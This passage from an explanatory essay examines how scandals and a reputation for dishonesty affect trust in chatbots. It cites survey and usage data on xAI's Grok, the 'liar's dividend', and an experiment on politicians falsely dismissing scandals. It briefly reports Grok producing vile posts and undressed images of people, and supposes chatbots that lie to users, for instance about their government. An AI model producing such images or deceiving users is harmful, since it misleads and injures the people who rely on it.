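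Many people may not have connected the scandal with the company. In a survey from March and April 2026, 80% of Americans had no opinion of xAI or didn't know the name. The survey covered the company but not Grok, which more people have probably heard of, so it may have missed some of the damage.

People who did follow the story may have already made up their minds. After a later row over Grok producing undressed images of people, YouGov found that British opinion of X, the social network that hosts Grok, had hardly changed. 12% viewed it favourably and 65% unfavourably, much as a year earlier.

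Grok remains a minor chatbot in the United States, where 8% of adults used it in February 2026. Morning Consult's *Grok's Awareness Is Rising Fast, But Conversion Is Not* found that people who had heard of Grok were less likely to be active users than people who had heard of other major brands. Grok's reputation and ChatGPT's head start are both possible reasons. Time spent per Grok user fell 13.5% in August 2026, while it grew 6.8% across the other chatbots that Apptopia tracks. A single month's figures can't show whether trust was a factor.

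The case also tests only part of the argument, because users saw Grok say something vile but did not learn that it had lied to them about, for example, their taxes. Someone who wanted help with code could deplore the posts and still expect the code to work. That is sensible if the fault is confined to politics, but users usually don't know enough about a chatbot's faults to tell whether it is.

### When people distrust true claims as well

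Like a general warning, a reputation for lying makes a chatbot's true answers less persuasive along with its false ones. Distrust of AI can also lead people to doubt genuine evidence. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage dishonest people gain when the public knows that convincing fakes exist, since they can then dismiss a real video as AI-generated. Tesla's lawyers, for example, argued that recordings of Musk's past statements about self-driving cars might be deepfakes. People can also doubt real evidence even when nobody lies about it. During the 2026 Iran war, so many AI-generated videos were circulating that people mistook a real one of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, for a fake.

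A politician can weaken the effect of a damaging report without proving it fake, and the arithmetic is the same as for a suspect chatbot. Suppose a report of a scandal would raise a voter's belief that the scandal happened from 50% to 90%. If the politician persuades the voter that there is a 20% chance the outlet would have published the story whether or not it was true, that belief rises only to 78%.

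*The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. More than 15,000 Americans read or watched reports of such scandals, and some then saw the politician's false denial. After written reports, the denial raised support for the politician by about 0.2 standard deviations. It worked better than apologising or staying silent. The denial was largely ineffective against video, and it didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

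So the tactic worked, but the experiments didn't find the collapse of trust that some people fear. The difference between text and video matters for chatbots because most of their answers are text. A politician could dismiss a chatbot's accurate summary of a scandal as a hallucination, since chatbots are widely known to hallucinate. No experiment has measured how well that would work. A reader could check the politician's claim by opening the original report, but Pew found that people clicked on an ordinary search result in only 8% of searches with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*.

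Sperber and colleagues point out that vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, not of trust. A vigilant user could believe a chatbot about grammar, check what it says about medicine, and ignore its opinion of the company that made it. Blanket distrust takes less effort, but it does the most harm where other sources are poor. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable, and this use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low. People there who give up on chatbots lose one way of checking the official story, though they may be even worse off if they trust a chatbot that lies only about their government.
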